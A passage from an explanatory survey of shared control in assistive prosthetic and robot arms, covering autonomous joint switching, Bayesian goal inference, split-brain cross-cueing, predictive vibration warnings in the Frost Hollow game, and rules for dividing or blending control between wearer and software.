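| Minutes spent switching, adaptive list | 4.9 | 9.8 | 10.5 |

All three users made roughly 30 per cent fewer switches. A perfect user with the fixed list would need 75 switches a round, and by the third round all three needed fewer. But only the experienced user clearly saved time. The first novice saved 1.1 minutes, which was less than the variation between that person's trials, and the second saved only about six seconds despite making 134 fewer switches.

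The novices lost the benefit because they stopped to check the arm's choices. Edwards saw them hesitate after a switch, and one explained that he paused to see whether the arm had chosen correctly. The novices could not memorize a changing list, so they had to listen for the name of the selected joint each time until they learned when the arm was usually right. The experienced user reported more trust in the arm's choices. One expert and two novices are too few to establish that practice closes the gap, but their behavior is consistent with that explanation.

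### Switching without a request

Even a perfect adaptive list requires one switch for every change of joint, or 35 a round in the ball task. Autonomous switching tries to remove these manual switches by changing joint before the user asks. To do this, the arm has to forecast *when* the user will want a different joint. Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski (2016), in *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch Between the Functions*, expressed this forecast as a general value function with an unusual choice of *Z* and *γ*.

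A switching sequence runs from the first switch until a joint moves again. *Z* is 1 for one step if the user ends up moving a different joint from before, and stays at 0 if the user goes back to the old one. *γ* is 1 during the sequence, so nothing is discounted, and 0 outside it. The total of *Z* over a sequence is therefore always 1 or 0, and its expected value is the probability that the user would accept a switch made now. The arm switches by itself when it is standing still and its forecast of this probability exceeds 0.3. The forecast for that state then rises if the user accepts the new joint by moving it, and falls if the user switches back.

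In the first experiment, an able-bodied expert used a game controller to swing a robot arm from side to side, opening and closing the gripper at each end. The arm began to switch by itself after about 70 seconds, when it had been in the same state four times. The published step size explains this reasonably well. Each accepted switch raised the forecast by about a tenth of its distance from 1, so the forecast would go from 0 to 0.10, 0.19, 0.27 and then 0.34. A more cautious threshold of 0.9 would have taken 22 repetitions. When the task changed and no longer required the gripper on the right-hand side, the expert had to correct the arm three times before it stopped switching there.

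A second able-bodied person did a similar three-minute task with muscle signals. When the arm gave no warning, this person was often unsure whether it was about to switch, and in one typical trial it switched by itself only once. When a vibration on the forearm warned of the coming switch, the arm made 12 of the switches itself. The person had less switching to do, but spent about as much time switching as with adaptive switching alone.

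The ball task was harder. Edwards tested it with three able-bodied people, one of whom was the experimenter. The experimenter often needed fewer than five manual switches in a round. Another participant sometimes got below the 35 that perfect adaptive switching would require. The third saved no manual switches, and that person's total went up once the arm's own switches were counted. Even the experimenter finished no faster than with adaptive switching, and took longer when using a joystick.

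Two mistakes caused much of the trouble. The arm learned that when it stops in line with a ball, the user usually wants another joint. But users also stopped there to adjust the arm's position, or because they had nudged a ball out of place, and the sensor readings were much the same in each case. Undoing a wrong switch could then take four more switches. The worse mistake was that the arm sometimes switched just as the user started to move again. The software counted the wrong joint's movement as acceptance, which made the mistake more likely next time. Edwards suggested a short delay after each automatic switch, during which movement would not count as approval, and a camera to detect whether the ball had already gone.

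The experimenter's counts may be low partly because the experimenter was skilled at being predictable. Edwards noticed that people who understood the software moved in repeatable ways that helped it learn, and often accepted the first joint it offered even when they would have picked another. It is uncertain whether someone cooking dinner would do the same.

### Inferring a goal

A stopped arm is hard to interpret because nothing in the forecast stands for the ball itself. Bayesian inference puts possible goals into the calculation explicitly. Suppose *g* is a goal, *u* the wearer's latest command and *c* the context. Then

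*p*(*g* | *u*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*u* | *g*) *p*(*g* | *c*).

The last factor is the *prior*, the probability of the goal given the context alone. The factor before it is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with this goal would give this command. Multiplying the two for every goal and scaling the products to add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, the probability of each goal after the command.

For example, there might be two cups on a table. From the context, the assistant gives the left cup a prior probability of 0.7 and the right cup 0.3. The wearer then pushes to the right. The probability of this push is 0.6 if the wearer wants the right cup and 0.2 if they want the left one, since they might push right by accident or to get around something.

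- For the left cup, 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
- For the right cup, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

The right cup's share is 0.18 / 0.32, or 0.56, so one push is just enough to outweigh the context. A second push to the right starts from 0.44 and 0.56 and raises the right cup's share to 0.79. Each push to the right multiplies the odds of the right cup by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.

Designers can measure the likelihoods, or assume that people prefer commands that move them efficiently toward their goal. A common form is *p*(*u* | *g*) ∝ exp(−*C*(*u*, *g*)), where the cost function *C* is higher when command *u* is a less efficient way to reach goal *g*. A push away from the desired cup makes the journey longer, so it is unlikely but not impossible. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* describes Jain and Argall's assistive robot arm, which uses probabilistic inference. People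 steer the arm with a joystick or by sipping and puffing on a tube, and its help depends on its confidence in the goal it has inferred.

### Gaze, cameras and the position of the arm

Context matters most when there are few commands. People usually look at an object shortly before they reach for it, so an eye tracker can supply evidence before any muscle signal does. Suppose a look at the right cup has probability 0.8 if the wearer wants it and 0.3 if they want the left one. With the same priors, one look raises the probability that they want the right cup from 0.3 to 0.53, almost as much as a push does. But people also look at obstacles, at the person talking to them, and, if they wear a prosthesis, at the prosthetic hand. A designer who assumes people look only at what they want will set the likelihoods too far apart.

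A camera can find the cups and so supply the list of goals. It can also show that one cup is empty, or that the ball Edwards's participants had already moved is no longer in its old place. A camera in the hand, as on the Hannes prosthesis, has a close view of the object but a poor view of the rest of the table.

The position of the arm helps in two ways. If the hand is already beside the left cup, the assistant should give that cup a higher prior. Muscle signals also change with posture, so a controller that accounts for posture can interpret them more accurately. Force sensors in the hand provide further context, since an apparent command to open is less likely to be real when the hand is holding a full cup in the air. However, the hand may be beside the left cup only because the wearer pushed it there. If the assistant counts those pushes and then treats the resulting position as new evidence,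 it counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident.

### Where goal inference breaks down

If the wearer wants the sugar bowl but the list contains only two cups, the probabilities of the cups still add up to 1. A few pushes toward the bowl may make the assistant almost certain that the wearer wants the cup nearest to it. Designers can add "something else" to the list, but that option becomes more probable only when the commands fit both cups badly, and the path to the sugar bowl may look just like the path to a cup.

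The calculation above treats each push as independent evidence, so noise can distort the result. A controller that samples muscle signals 50 times a second may record a twitch lasting a fifth of a second as ten pushes. Ten pushes to the right would multiply the odds that the director wants the right-hand cup by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, making the assistant practically certain because of one twitch. To avoid this, the assistant has to treat neighbouring samples as a single piece of evidence or give each one much less weight.

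People also change their minds, and the assistant is slow to adjust because its calculation assumes that the goal stays the same. Suppose the wearer really did push right ten times, then notices that the right cup is dirty and wants the left one. If every command is a push left or right, a left push has probability 0.8 for someone who wants the left cup and 0.4 for someone who wants the right, so each left push only halves the odds of the right cup. The wearer would have to push left 15 times before the assistant rated the left cup more likely.

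The assistant can allow for a change of goal by assuming, before each push, a chance of, say, 5 per cent that the wearer has switched. The probability of the right-hand cup then levels off at about 0.97, however many times the wearer pushes right, and four pushes to the left are enough to reverse the estimate. But this also makes the assistant react more strongly to four accidental pushes.

An assistant that filters out a surprising command may take the user to the wrong place if the command was intended, and one that obeys it gives no help if the command was noise. Song, Du and colleagues (2025) call this the action-noise dilemma in *Robot Trajectron V2*. Some earlier systems returned control to the user whenever the disagreement between user and assistant exceeded a threshold. Song and colleagues object that a large disagreement doesn't prove that the user meant the command, and that nobody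 has a principled way to set the threshold.

Song and colleagues applied the rule from the two-cup example to steering a robot among obstacles, but with a prior that a neural network learns from recorded behaviour. The network takes into account how the robot has moved so far and can represent several possible routes at once. A separate model describes how noisy the user's commands are. A surprising command therefore counts for more when the prior is uncertain and for less when the input device is unreliable. They tested the system with people using a keyboard and with monkeys steering through neural implants, and found that it estimated intent better than existing methods. If a command is equally likely to be a slip or a change of mind, the system still needs further commands or more context to tell which it was. The device has to do something in the meantime, and what it does depends on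 how control is divided.

### Vision and language models

A list of goals written in advance will always miss some. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, can propose goals from the scene itself. *Casper* (2025) uses them to infer diverse intentions from people steering a robot. *I See What You Want* (2026) infers intent at more than one level from the visual history of such steering. For a wearer at breakfast, the levels might be "make coffee" and, within that, "pick up the jug".

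The levels would let the assistant distinguish movements that start the same way. If a full jug is beside an empty cup, pouring is likely, so the wrist should tilt. If a full cup has no other container nearby, drinking is more likely, so the wrist should keep the cup level. Classifying muscle signals or forecasting joint movement would not reveal this difference.

But a model's inferences from the scene mostly reflect what people in general do with jugs and cups. They belong in the prior of the Bayesian calculation, and a wearer who wants to water a plant with the coffee must still be able to overrule them with a few pushes. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy* warns that inference methods based on deep learning perform poorly on intentions unlike those in their training data, and often do not show how they reached an answer. Training on more images and text reduces the number of unfamiliar intentions,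 but does not enable the assistant to identify those that remain.

Speed has become less of an obstacle. *I See What You Want* cites TurboVLA, a 2026 model that turns images and instructions into robot actions 32 times a second on a desktop graphics card. Each output takes about 31 milliseconds, well under the 100 to 125 milliseconds available to a prosthesis. The card is far too big to wear and draws far too much power. A larger computer elsewhere could identify the goals, since the objects on a table change slowly, and a processor in the arm could calculate each push.

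## How the two signal to each other

The director gives most commands only to move the arm. But either partner can also act to inform the other. The director can make a movement easier to interpret, and the assistant can signal its predictions with a sound or a vibration. Pilarski and colleagues found a model for two such partners in people with surgically separated brain hemispheres.

### Two hemispheres in one body

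The corpus callosum is a band of nerve fibres that links the two halves of the brain. After surgeons cut it, each hemisphere receives only the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most patients, only the left hemisphere can produce speech. A number that appears on the patient's left reaches only the right hemisphere, so the patient should be unable to say it.

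The patients mentioned earlier got around this by nodding the number so that the left hemisphere could count the nods. Neuroscientists call it *cross-cueing* when one hemisphere uses the body or the surroundings to pass information to the other.

*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from both sides of a dispute about these patients, describes a more elaborate case. MacKay and MacKay flashed a digit on the left and trained the patient to play a guessing game. The patient guessed aloud, and the patient's left hand pointed up if the digit was higher than the guess or down if it was lower. Someone who always guesses the middle of the remaining range can find any digit from 0 to 9 in at most four guesses. These two signals were enough because both hemispheres knew the possible answers. The review also gives a less dramatic explanation, that the patient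 may have known the digit all along and only had trouble finding the word for it.

Other patients managed to describe a picture that only the right hemisphere had received. Their first remarks were vague. Because the right hemisphere understands speech, it could follow these remarks and occasionally contribute one crucial word, which made the next remark more specific.

The left hemisphere also explains actions that it did not start. Michael Gazzaniga reported an experiment in which the left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken's claw and the right a picture of snow. When the patient picked related pictures from a table, the right hand chose a chicken and the left hand a shovel. Asked why, the patient answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had no access to the picture of snow,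 so it produced a reason from the information it had. Gazzaniga called this process the *interpreter*.

Pilarski and colleagues hoped the interpreter might help people accept an assistant. A wearer may dislike a prosthesis that makes movements they did not command. If the interpreter accounts for those movements as it accounted for the shovel, the wearer may experience them as their own. The researchers thought this would probably require some sensory feedback from the arm.

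### How far the comparison holds

The comparison assumes that cutting the corpus callosum leaves two agents in one body, which researchers dispute. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on a patient who matched pictures better when they appeared on the left and named them better when they appeared on the right, as one would expect of a divided brain. But it made no difference whether the patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, so action seemed mostly unified even though perception seemed divided.

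De Haan and colleagues give three possible explanations. Deeper connections that the surgeons left intact may carry some information across. Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. The hemispheres may also be cross-cueing, perhaps through eye or face movements too small for an experimenter to notice. The reviewers agreed that the evidence could not settle whether such a patient has one consciousness or two. Pinto, Villa and colleagues have since argued in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) that automatic processes are split but conscious ones remain unified.

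Newer patients look more like the classic ones. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested three people whose corpus callosum was completely cut and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same finger either on that hand or on the other one. Guessing would give one correct answer in four or five.

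| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Some of these counts are very small, partly because the experimenters stopped when a patient became frustrated. Still, all three patients who had the full operation failed to transfer touch between the hands. Bekir and colleagues suggest that cross-cueing may explain the unity that Pinto found. One patient, TJ, also provided a new example of the interpreter. She could not arrange coloured blocks with her right hand and said that something was wrong with her vision, but her left hand then completed most of the patterns quickly.

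BT is the more surprising case because the researchers had expected him to transfer visual information but not touch, and he transferred everything. Brain imaging in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander and colleagues, 2025) supports this result, showing that a small remnant of the corpus callosum can keep the two hemispheres working as one network. This is encouraging for anyone connecting a person and a prosthesis through a narrow channel. But BT had about six years to adapt, and a centimetre of nerve fibres still carries far more information than two muscle signals.

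The comparison is least encouraging when the hemispheres conflict. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. They experience the movement as an annoying fault in the limb. They don't report a second personality, or make up a reason for the movement and accept it. So a wearer might well accept an unrequested movement that suits their purpose, like the choice of the shovel, and disown one that doesn't.

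### Signals between people

A *cue* is a sign, deliberate or not, that lets one partner infer what the other intends. When two people carry a sofa towards a hallway, one may look left before stepping left. The other can use this cue to start turning the sofa, even if the first person did not mean to give it. When two people reach for the same object, a brief hesitation by one can show that they are willing to let the other go first.

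People can also produce such signs on purpose. Pilarski and colleagues describe this as compression. The sender replaces a message with a much smaller sign, and the receiver has to reconstruct the message from it, perhaps wrongly. The exchange lasts only if it benefits both of them. Otherwise, the receiver will ignore the signals or the sender will stop sending them.

In the 2013 account of human signalling by Pezzulo and colleagues, a person who exaggerates a movement to make it clearer gives up some efficiency, and has to weigh this against the benefit of being understood. According to *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022), Pezzulo's group regarded signalling as an intentional strategy that works alongside automatic prediction and imitation, and thought it especially useful when the context leaves a person's intentions ambiguous. Someone reaching for the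 only cup on a table, for example, has little reason to exaggerate the movement.

Candidi and colleagues (2015) studied leaders and followers who repeated a joint action many times. Pilarski and colleagues cite the precisely shaped movements in that study as an example of signals sent through the action itself. They liken the director to the leader and the assistant to the follower. This kind of signalling suits a prosthesis because the director has to move the arm anyway and can signal by how they move it, without extra electrodes.

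A third party can help the partners agree on what their signals mean. Guide-dog instructors teach the dog to respond to commands in ways that would be odd in a pet, such as tugging slightly on the lead during a walk. They then teach the future owner which words the dog knows and how it will respond. A prosthetist could do the same for a wearer and a new arm, so that the two would start with some signals already agreed.

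### Predictable and legible motion

Roboticists call a movement *predictable* if it is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out early from the movement. Predictability concerns the probability of a movement given the goal, and legibility the probability of a goal given the movement so far.

Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart and the hand starts 40 centimetres directly in front of the midpoint between them. The most predictable path to the right-hand cup is a straight line of 41.2 centimetres. Halfway along it, the hand is only 5 centimetres to the right of centre. A more legible path swings out to 15 centimetres right of centre by that stage, then comes back to the cup. This path is at least 45.6 centimetres long, about 11 per cent longer than the straight line.

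Suppose the observer initially considers the cups equally likely goals, then halves the likelihood of each one for every 4 centimetres that the path so far has added to the shortest route to it.

- On the straight path, the hand has added nothing to the route to the right cup and 4.4 centimetres to the route to the left one. The observer gives the right cup a probability of 0.68.
- On the curved path, the hand has added 4.4 centimetres to the route to the right cup and 15.8 to the route to the left one. The probability of the right cup is 0.88.

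The detour therefore makes the observer much more confident halfway through the reach. If the observer already knew which cup the person wanted, the detour would only waste time and look strange.

Legible movement by the director lets the assistant identify the goal sooner and start turning the wrist, and legible movement by the assistant gives the director more time to object. But the two share one arm. A clear, sweeping movement doesn't disturb a person watching a separate robot, whereas the wearer of a prosthesis feels the sweep in the stump and may be holding a full cup.

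Exaggeration also takes extra effort for a director who can move only one joint at a time, because a curved path may require another switch. Repetition takes less effort, and it helped the software in Edwards's experiments. But it makes the director predictable only to an assistant that has encountered the task before.

### Warnings before contact

Signals from the arm to the wearer are usually called feedback. The simplest kind reports what a sensor measures now, such as contact with an object. An assistant that has learned to make predictions can also warn the wearer about what is likely to happen next.

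Parker and colleagues compared the two in the 2014 experiment with blindfolds and noise-cancelling headphones. Participants moved the extra robotic arm back and forth in a confined space and had to bring it as close as possible to the walls without touching them. In some trials the arm gave no signals. In others it signalled when it hit a wall, or gave a signal that grew stronger as its learned prediction of an impact rose. Participants did not know whether the signals came from contact or from predictions.

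Pilarski and colleagues measured the current the motors drew, which rises when an arm pushes against a wall, and counted how often the arm crossed the space. They reported that predictive signals greatly reduced the current compared with contact signals, and that the arm crossed more often, so people did not avoid the walls just by moving less. The account does not give the number of participants or the average number of crossings, so it is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

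Predictions had an advantage because a contact signal arrives only when the motor is already pushing against the wall. But in that experiment the walls stayed in the same place, which made impacts easy to learn, and the participants could not see or hear. In Parker's later experiment with fragile cups, predictions did not have the same advantage. Predictive feedback probably helps most when the assistant can foresee something the director cannot sense in time.

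In 2019 Parker and colleagues used a fixed threshold, based on readings from the arm's real motor sensors, to turn predictions into vibration.

### Pavlovian signalling

Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food, and began to salivate when they heard it. Learning changed when they salivated, but salivating was an inborn reflex. In *Pavlovian signalling*, an agent likewise learns a prediction, and a fixed rule turns the prediction into a signal for another agent. In the simplest case, the arm vibrates whenever the prediction is above a threshold.

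The assistant has to learn only how to predict, not how to communicate. For the assistant, the signal's meaning depends on the event it predicts, the discount factor, the policy it assumes and the threshold. The director can learn from experience what usually follows a vibration without knowing any of these. Pilarski and colleagues therefore place the method between signals with a fixed meaning and communication systems that both partners have to learn from scratch.

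Suppose the prediction is a general value function, the discounted total introduced earlier, and the event is a collision that lasts one time step. If the collision is certain to happen *k* steps from now, the prediction is

*v* = *γ*^(*k* − 1).

| Steps until the collision | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction with *γ* = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
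| Prediction with *γ* = 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the signal comes on seven steps ahead if the discount factor *γ* is 0.9 and four steps ahead if it is 0.8. In an arm that updates 20 times a second, seven steps last about a third of a second. To give more than a second of warning with the same threshold, the designer would need a *γ* of about 0.97, which gives 23 steps.

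If the collision is uncertain, the warning gets shorter. If it happens only 60 per cent of the time and *γ* = 0.9, the prediction is 0.6 one step ahead, 0.54 two steps ahead and 0.49 three steps ahead, so the signal comes on two steps before the event instead of seven. If the probability is below 0.5, the signal never comes on. A silent arm can therefore mean either that a collision is far away or that it is close but not very likely.

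A countdown avoids some of this confusion by predicting the number of steps until the event. The predicted sum adds 1 for each step, without discounting, and stops at the event. The arm vibrates when the predicted number falls to, say, three.

The two kinds of prediction also make different mistakes at the start. An untrained predictor usually begins at zero. For the first kind, zero means nothing is coming, so the device stays silent until it has learned. For a countdown, zero means the event is about to happen, so the device signals all the time. In simulations by Pilarski and colleagues, the first kind gave consistent signals after about 200 steps, and the countdown took about 100 steps to start falling silent between events.

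### The Frost Hollow

Those simulations used a simple game called the Frost Hollow. A player stands in a forest clearing and collects heat from a sunbeam in the middle. Enough heat earns a point. Every so often a cold wind blows, and a player who is not in shelter loses all the heat collected. Shelter is a few steps away, so the player has to leave the sunbeam before the wind starts.

In the computer version, one program played and another predicted. The predictor's only input was whether the wind was blowing, and it sent the player a single on-or-off signal. The player learned by reinforcement, and the signal had no built-in meaning for it. The wind came at fixed, random, or gradually drifting intervals.

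*Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the player earned nothing in the standard version of the game without a predictor, but earned points steadily with most of the learned predictors. In the best cases it did about as well as with an "oracle" that knew exactly when the wind would come. The predictor learned within 500 steps, while the player needed around 600 rounds of 1,000 steps each to make full use of the signal, more than a thousand times as long. If this carried over to a prosthesis, learning what to do with a signal would be the slow part, although a person starts with far more knowledge than this program did.

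An inaccurate predictor could still be useful. One predictor could not keep track of time, and its predictions moved in the wrong direction as the wind approached. But with the right learning rate, they crossed the threshold at moments the player could learn to use.

### A human player

Pilarski and colleagues then built the clearing in virtual reality. The player walked around a three-by-two-metre space with a controller in each hand. The left one vibrated while the wind blew, and the right one vibrated when the predictor forecast wind. The wind lasted four seconds and came at intervals of 16 to 26 seconds. Filling up with heat took almost 27 seconds in the sunbeam, so a player nearly always had to leave and return at least once for each point. Birdsong and other sounds made it harder to keep count.

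Because of pandemic restrictions, the study had only one participant, a 40-year-old man from the research team. He played 90 trials of five minutes each. The researchers hid the order of the trials from him and had other people analyse the results, but he knew the game and the software well.

He played with no predictor or with one of two kinds. One divided the time since the last wind into equal half-second intervals, while the other used intervals that grew longer as time passed. The longer intervals made the second predictor less precise, but it learned faster because each wind taught it about a longer stretch of time.

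Neither predictor increased his points by a statistically significant amount. When the wind came at fixed intervals, he spent less time in it with either predictor than without one. At random intervals, only the coarser predictor reduced his time in the wind, but he also collected less heat with it because he had become more cautious and spent less time in the sunbeam. When the intervals drifted, neither predictor made a clear difference to his exposure to the wind.

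The coarser predictor was often more useful to him because, in a five-minute session, learning quickly mattered more than the greater accuracy the other eventually reached. When the wind came at fixed intervals, the coarser predictor gave reliable warnings after the second wind, while the other took until about the sixth or seventh.

He also used the signals in ways the designers had not planned. He compared them with his own count, and when one came too late to act on, he called it a "checksum". At other times he stayed in the sunbeam after the warning because he knew roughly how long he had left. He earned a point between the signal and the wind 14 times, 13 of them with the coarser predictor. That may show trust, but the coarser predictor also gave earlier warnings, which left him more time to risk staying.

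### Late, false and constant signals

The participant needed 0.89 seconds to get out of the wind's reach. A signal that gave him less time could not protect him, though it could confirm what he already thought. The right threshold therefore depends on both how good the prediction is and how quickly the director can respond. Someone who has to co-contract to select another joint needs an earlier warning than someone who only has to relax a muscle.

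Unreliable signals can change how the director works. In one trial with random intervals, the predictor gave its first useful warning at the fourth wind and then failed at five of the next six. The participant was caught several times. By the eleventh wind he had gone back to counting for himself and was leaving the sunbeam long before he needed to. When the signals were good, he sometimes noticed, with some panic, that he had stopped counting without deciding to. He also thought he had begun to rely on the predictor too early, partly because counting was so tiring.

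Designers can avoid missed warnings by lowering the threshold, but this produces more false alarms. Suppose a wall is close at 10 per cent of moments. If the arm vibrates at 90 per cent of those moments and at 10 per cent of the others, half of its vibrations are false alarms. If a lower threshold raises these figures to 99 and 30 per cent, the arm rarely misses a close wall, but it vibrates more than a third of the time and nearly three in four vibrations are false. The director then has to slow down for each vibration or learn to ignore them, including the real warnings.

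Even accurate signals can make a director perform worse if the director does not need them. In an easier version of the Frost Hollow, the player could collect enough heat for a point between two winds without having to run for shelter. A player with no partner learned to stay in the sunbeam, but one that received the oracle's perfect warnings did worse because it first had to learn to ignore them. A person who can see the wall may also have to learn to ignore the machine's signals.

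A richer signal might solve part of the problem. Edwards and colleagues varied the strength of the vibration according to the strength of the arm's prediction that the user would want another joint, and users often moved the next joint before a separate cue announced the switch. In a preliminary test, Pilarski and colleagues replaced the single on-or-off signal in the computer game with sets of three or five signals. Players seemed to learn more slowly but did better in the end. The researchers also suggested letting the threshold adapt during use. That could correct warnings that come too early or too late, but a director who has learned how long they have after each vibration would have to relearn it.

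## How control of the device is divided

Each motor can carry out only one command at a time, so an arbitration rule has to turn the partners' two proposals into one. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* lists several such rules. A designer can fix each partner's share in advance, switch control between the partners, give them different joints, or mix their commands continuously. On a shared steering wheel or handle, the partners mix their commands through the forces they apply. If the robot already has a trained policy, the director may only have to correct it when it goes wrong.

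### Taking turns

A person and a machine can share a device by taking turns controlling it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, mention a robot that completes a grasp by itself once the hand is close to an object. With a prosthesis, the wearer would bring the hand up to a cup, the software would close the fingers, and the wearer would then lift the cup.

The designer has to decide what triggers the handover, such as a distance, a button or an estimate of the person's state. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried using an estimate of the person's state with people operating two robot arms remotely. The operator moves a pair of leader arms by hand, and a pair of follower arms copies them. Software estimates the operator's mood from video of the face, heart signals and arm movements. If the estimated probability of frustration, stress,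 fatigue or sadness stays above a threshold for one second, the software takes over one side and moves that arm to an object, while the operator keeps control of the other. The leader arm on the assisted side moves too, so the operator can feel that the software is in control.

In a study of 30 people, this assistance increased the estimated moods that the researchers class as productive (focused or happy) by up to 39.7 per cent compared with unaided operation, while task performance stayed about the same. The software keeps control until it finishes, an error occurs or the operator stops it, even if the operator's mood improves before then.

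Taking turns prevents contradictory commands, but the director can't correct a small error during the assistant's turn without ending that turn. At each handover, the director may also be wrong about who is in control. If a wearer tenses the biceps to adjust the elbow while the software is in control, nothing happens, but the same contraction moves the arm if the software hands back control a moment later.

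### Dividing the joints

The person and the machine can work at the same time if they control different joints. The camera-guided wrist on the Hannes prosthesis divides control both by joint and by phase. According to Liang and colleagues, the wearer decides when to change phase and carries out the final grasp.

In that arrangement, the software always controls the wrist. *A collaborative approach to the simultaneous multi-joint control of a prosthetic arm* (Sherstan, Modayil and Pilarski, 2015) describes a division that changes from moment to moment. The user controls whichever joint they have selected, as in ordinary sequential switching, and the software controls all the others.

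The software has to know where to move the unselected joints. An earlier version from the same laboratory received the target angles from a program. The 2015 version learned them by watching the user. For each joint, a general value function predicted the angle about 0.7 seconds ahead, and the software moved the joint towards that angle at a speed of

*V* = (*P* − *θ*) × *f* × *k*,

where *P* is the predicted angle, *θ* the present angle, *f* the number of updates per second and *k* a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that keeps the movement gentle. With 30 updates a second and *k* = 0.1, a joint that is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its predicted angle moves at 0.3 radians a second.

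Two restrictions kept the user in charge. The unselected joints moved only while the user was moving the selected one, so relaxing the muscles stopped the whole arm. After every switch, the user also had half a second of purely manual control to make a correction.

*Towards Prosthetic Arms as Wearable Intelligent Robots*, a master's thesis (Sherstan, 2015), describes the test in detail. A desk-mounted robot arm had to move a metal rod in its gripper along an angled channel between two barriers and back. This is hard to do one joint at a time because the rod can only move in steps. The user controlled the shoulder or the elbow with muscle signals from the forearms. The software learned from 30 manual circuits, which took about 16 minutes, and then shared control for 53 more circuits.

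| | Manual control | Shared control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per circuit | 32.3 s | 26.3 s |
| Fastest circuit | 21.9 s | 14.9 s |
| Average switches per circuit | 15.1 | 7.8 |
| Fewest switches in a circuit | 10 | 1 |

Each circuit included ten seconds of compulsory waiting at the barriers, so the time spent moving fell proportionally more than the total time, from about 22 seconds to 16. But the only participant was Sherstan, who has two intact arms. All the manual circuits came first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement, although Sherstan already had experience of the task. The comparison also favoured the software, because the joint the user controlled could move at no more than 0.2 radians a second and the software's joint had no such limit.

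The arm often touched the walls of the channel, but the task didn't penalize this. In the circuit with the most switches, the user seems to have expected the software to start moving again sooner than it did, and drove the rod straight into the upper wall three times. The predictions were also late, often changing only after the user had started to move, probably because the software couldn't use its description of the arm's state to distinguish a pause before the movement from the start of the movement.

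The software moved a joint towards its prediction and then learned from that movement as if the user had made it, so its predictions could become self-fulfilling. Any assistant that learns while it acts will face this problem. The small value of *k* and a small learning step kept the paths stable during the experiment, though Sherstan did not claim that they had settled.

When the person and the machine each control different joints, they can't send conflicting commands to the same motor, but they can still conflict over what the hand does. For example, if the machine controls the wrist and keeps a cup level, it can prevent the wearer from pouring.

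### Blending two commands

Blending gives both partners a say in the same joint. The device moves according to

*u* = (1 − *a*) × director's command + *a* × assistant's command,

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. At *a* = 0 the director has full control, and at *a* = 1 the assistant does. If the director commands a wrist speed of 10 degrees a second, the assistant commands 20, and *a* is 0.3, the wrist turns at 13. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that switching is the special case in which *a* is always 0 or 1.

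In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) used this rule to describe many kinds of assistance that had looked unrelated. They concluded that *a* should change during use with the assistant's confidence in itself and in the user, and should also depend on who the user is.

A designer can measure the assistant's confidence by *p*, the probability of the most likely goal. In the earlier example of two cups, one push to the right gave the right-hand cup a probability of 0.56, and a second push raised it to 0.79. With two goals, 0.5 means that both are equally likely, so a designer might set the assistant's share of control to *a* = 2*p* − 1. The assistant would then get 12 per cent of the control after one push and 58 per cent after two.

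An early experiment used distance instead. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa defined confidence as

*c* = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*),

where *d* is the distance to the object that the assistant has picked as the target and *D* is a fixed range. If *D* is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0 at that distance, 0.75 at 10 centimetres and 1 at contact. They then compared two ways of turning confidence into *a*. The *timid* rule raised *a* with confidence but stopped at a maximum, so the user never lost control. The *aggressive* rule gave the robot full control as soon as confidence passed a minimum.

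Eight students steered a robot by moving their arms, which a camera tracked, and tried to make it grasp the farther of two objects. The robot's policy headed for the correct object in half of the tasks, and in the rest it headed for whichever object was nearer, which was the wrong one at the start. Tasks with the wrong policy took 30 seconds longer on average, and tasks under the aggressive rule took 19 seconds longer overall than those under the timid one. The aggressive rule was faster for every student when the grasp was hard and the policy was right, but it slowed them most when the policy was wrong. The students mostly preferred the faster rule, though on easy tasks some gave up a little speed to stay in control.

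The experiment also shows a weakness in using distance to measure confidence. Someone reaching for the far object starts close to the near one, so the formula gives high confidence when the assistant has picked the wrong target. Being close to an object is some evidence of wanting it, but the formula ignores all other evidence, including which way the person is pushing.

Other researchers have let a learning algorithm or the user set *a*. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to train the arbitration rule. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project let people with and without spinal cord injuries say aloud how they wanted the rule to change, and adjusted it accordingly.

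### Two safe commands that make a crash

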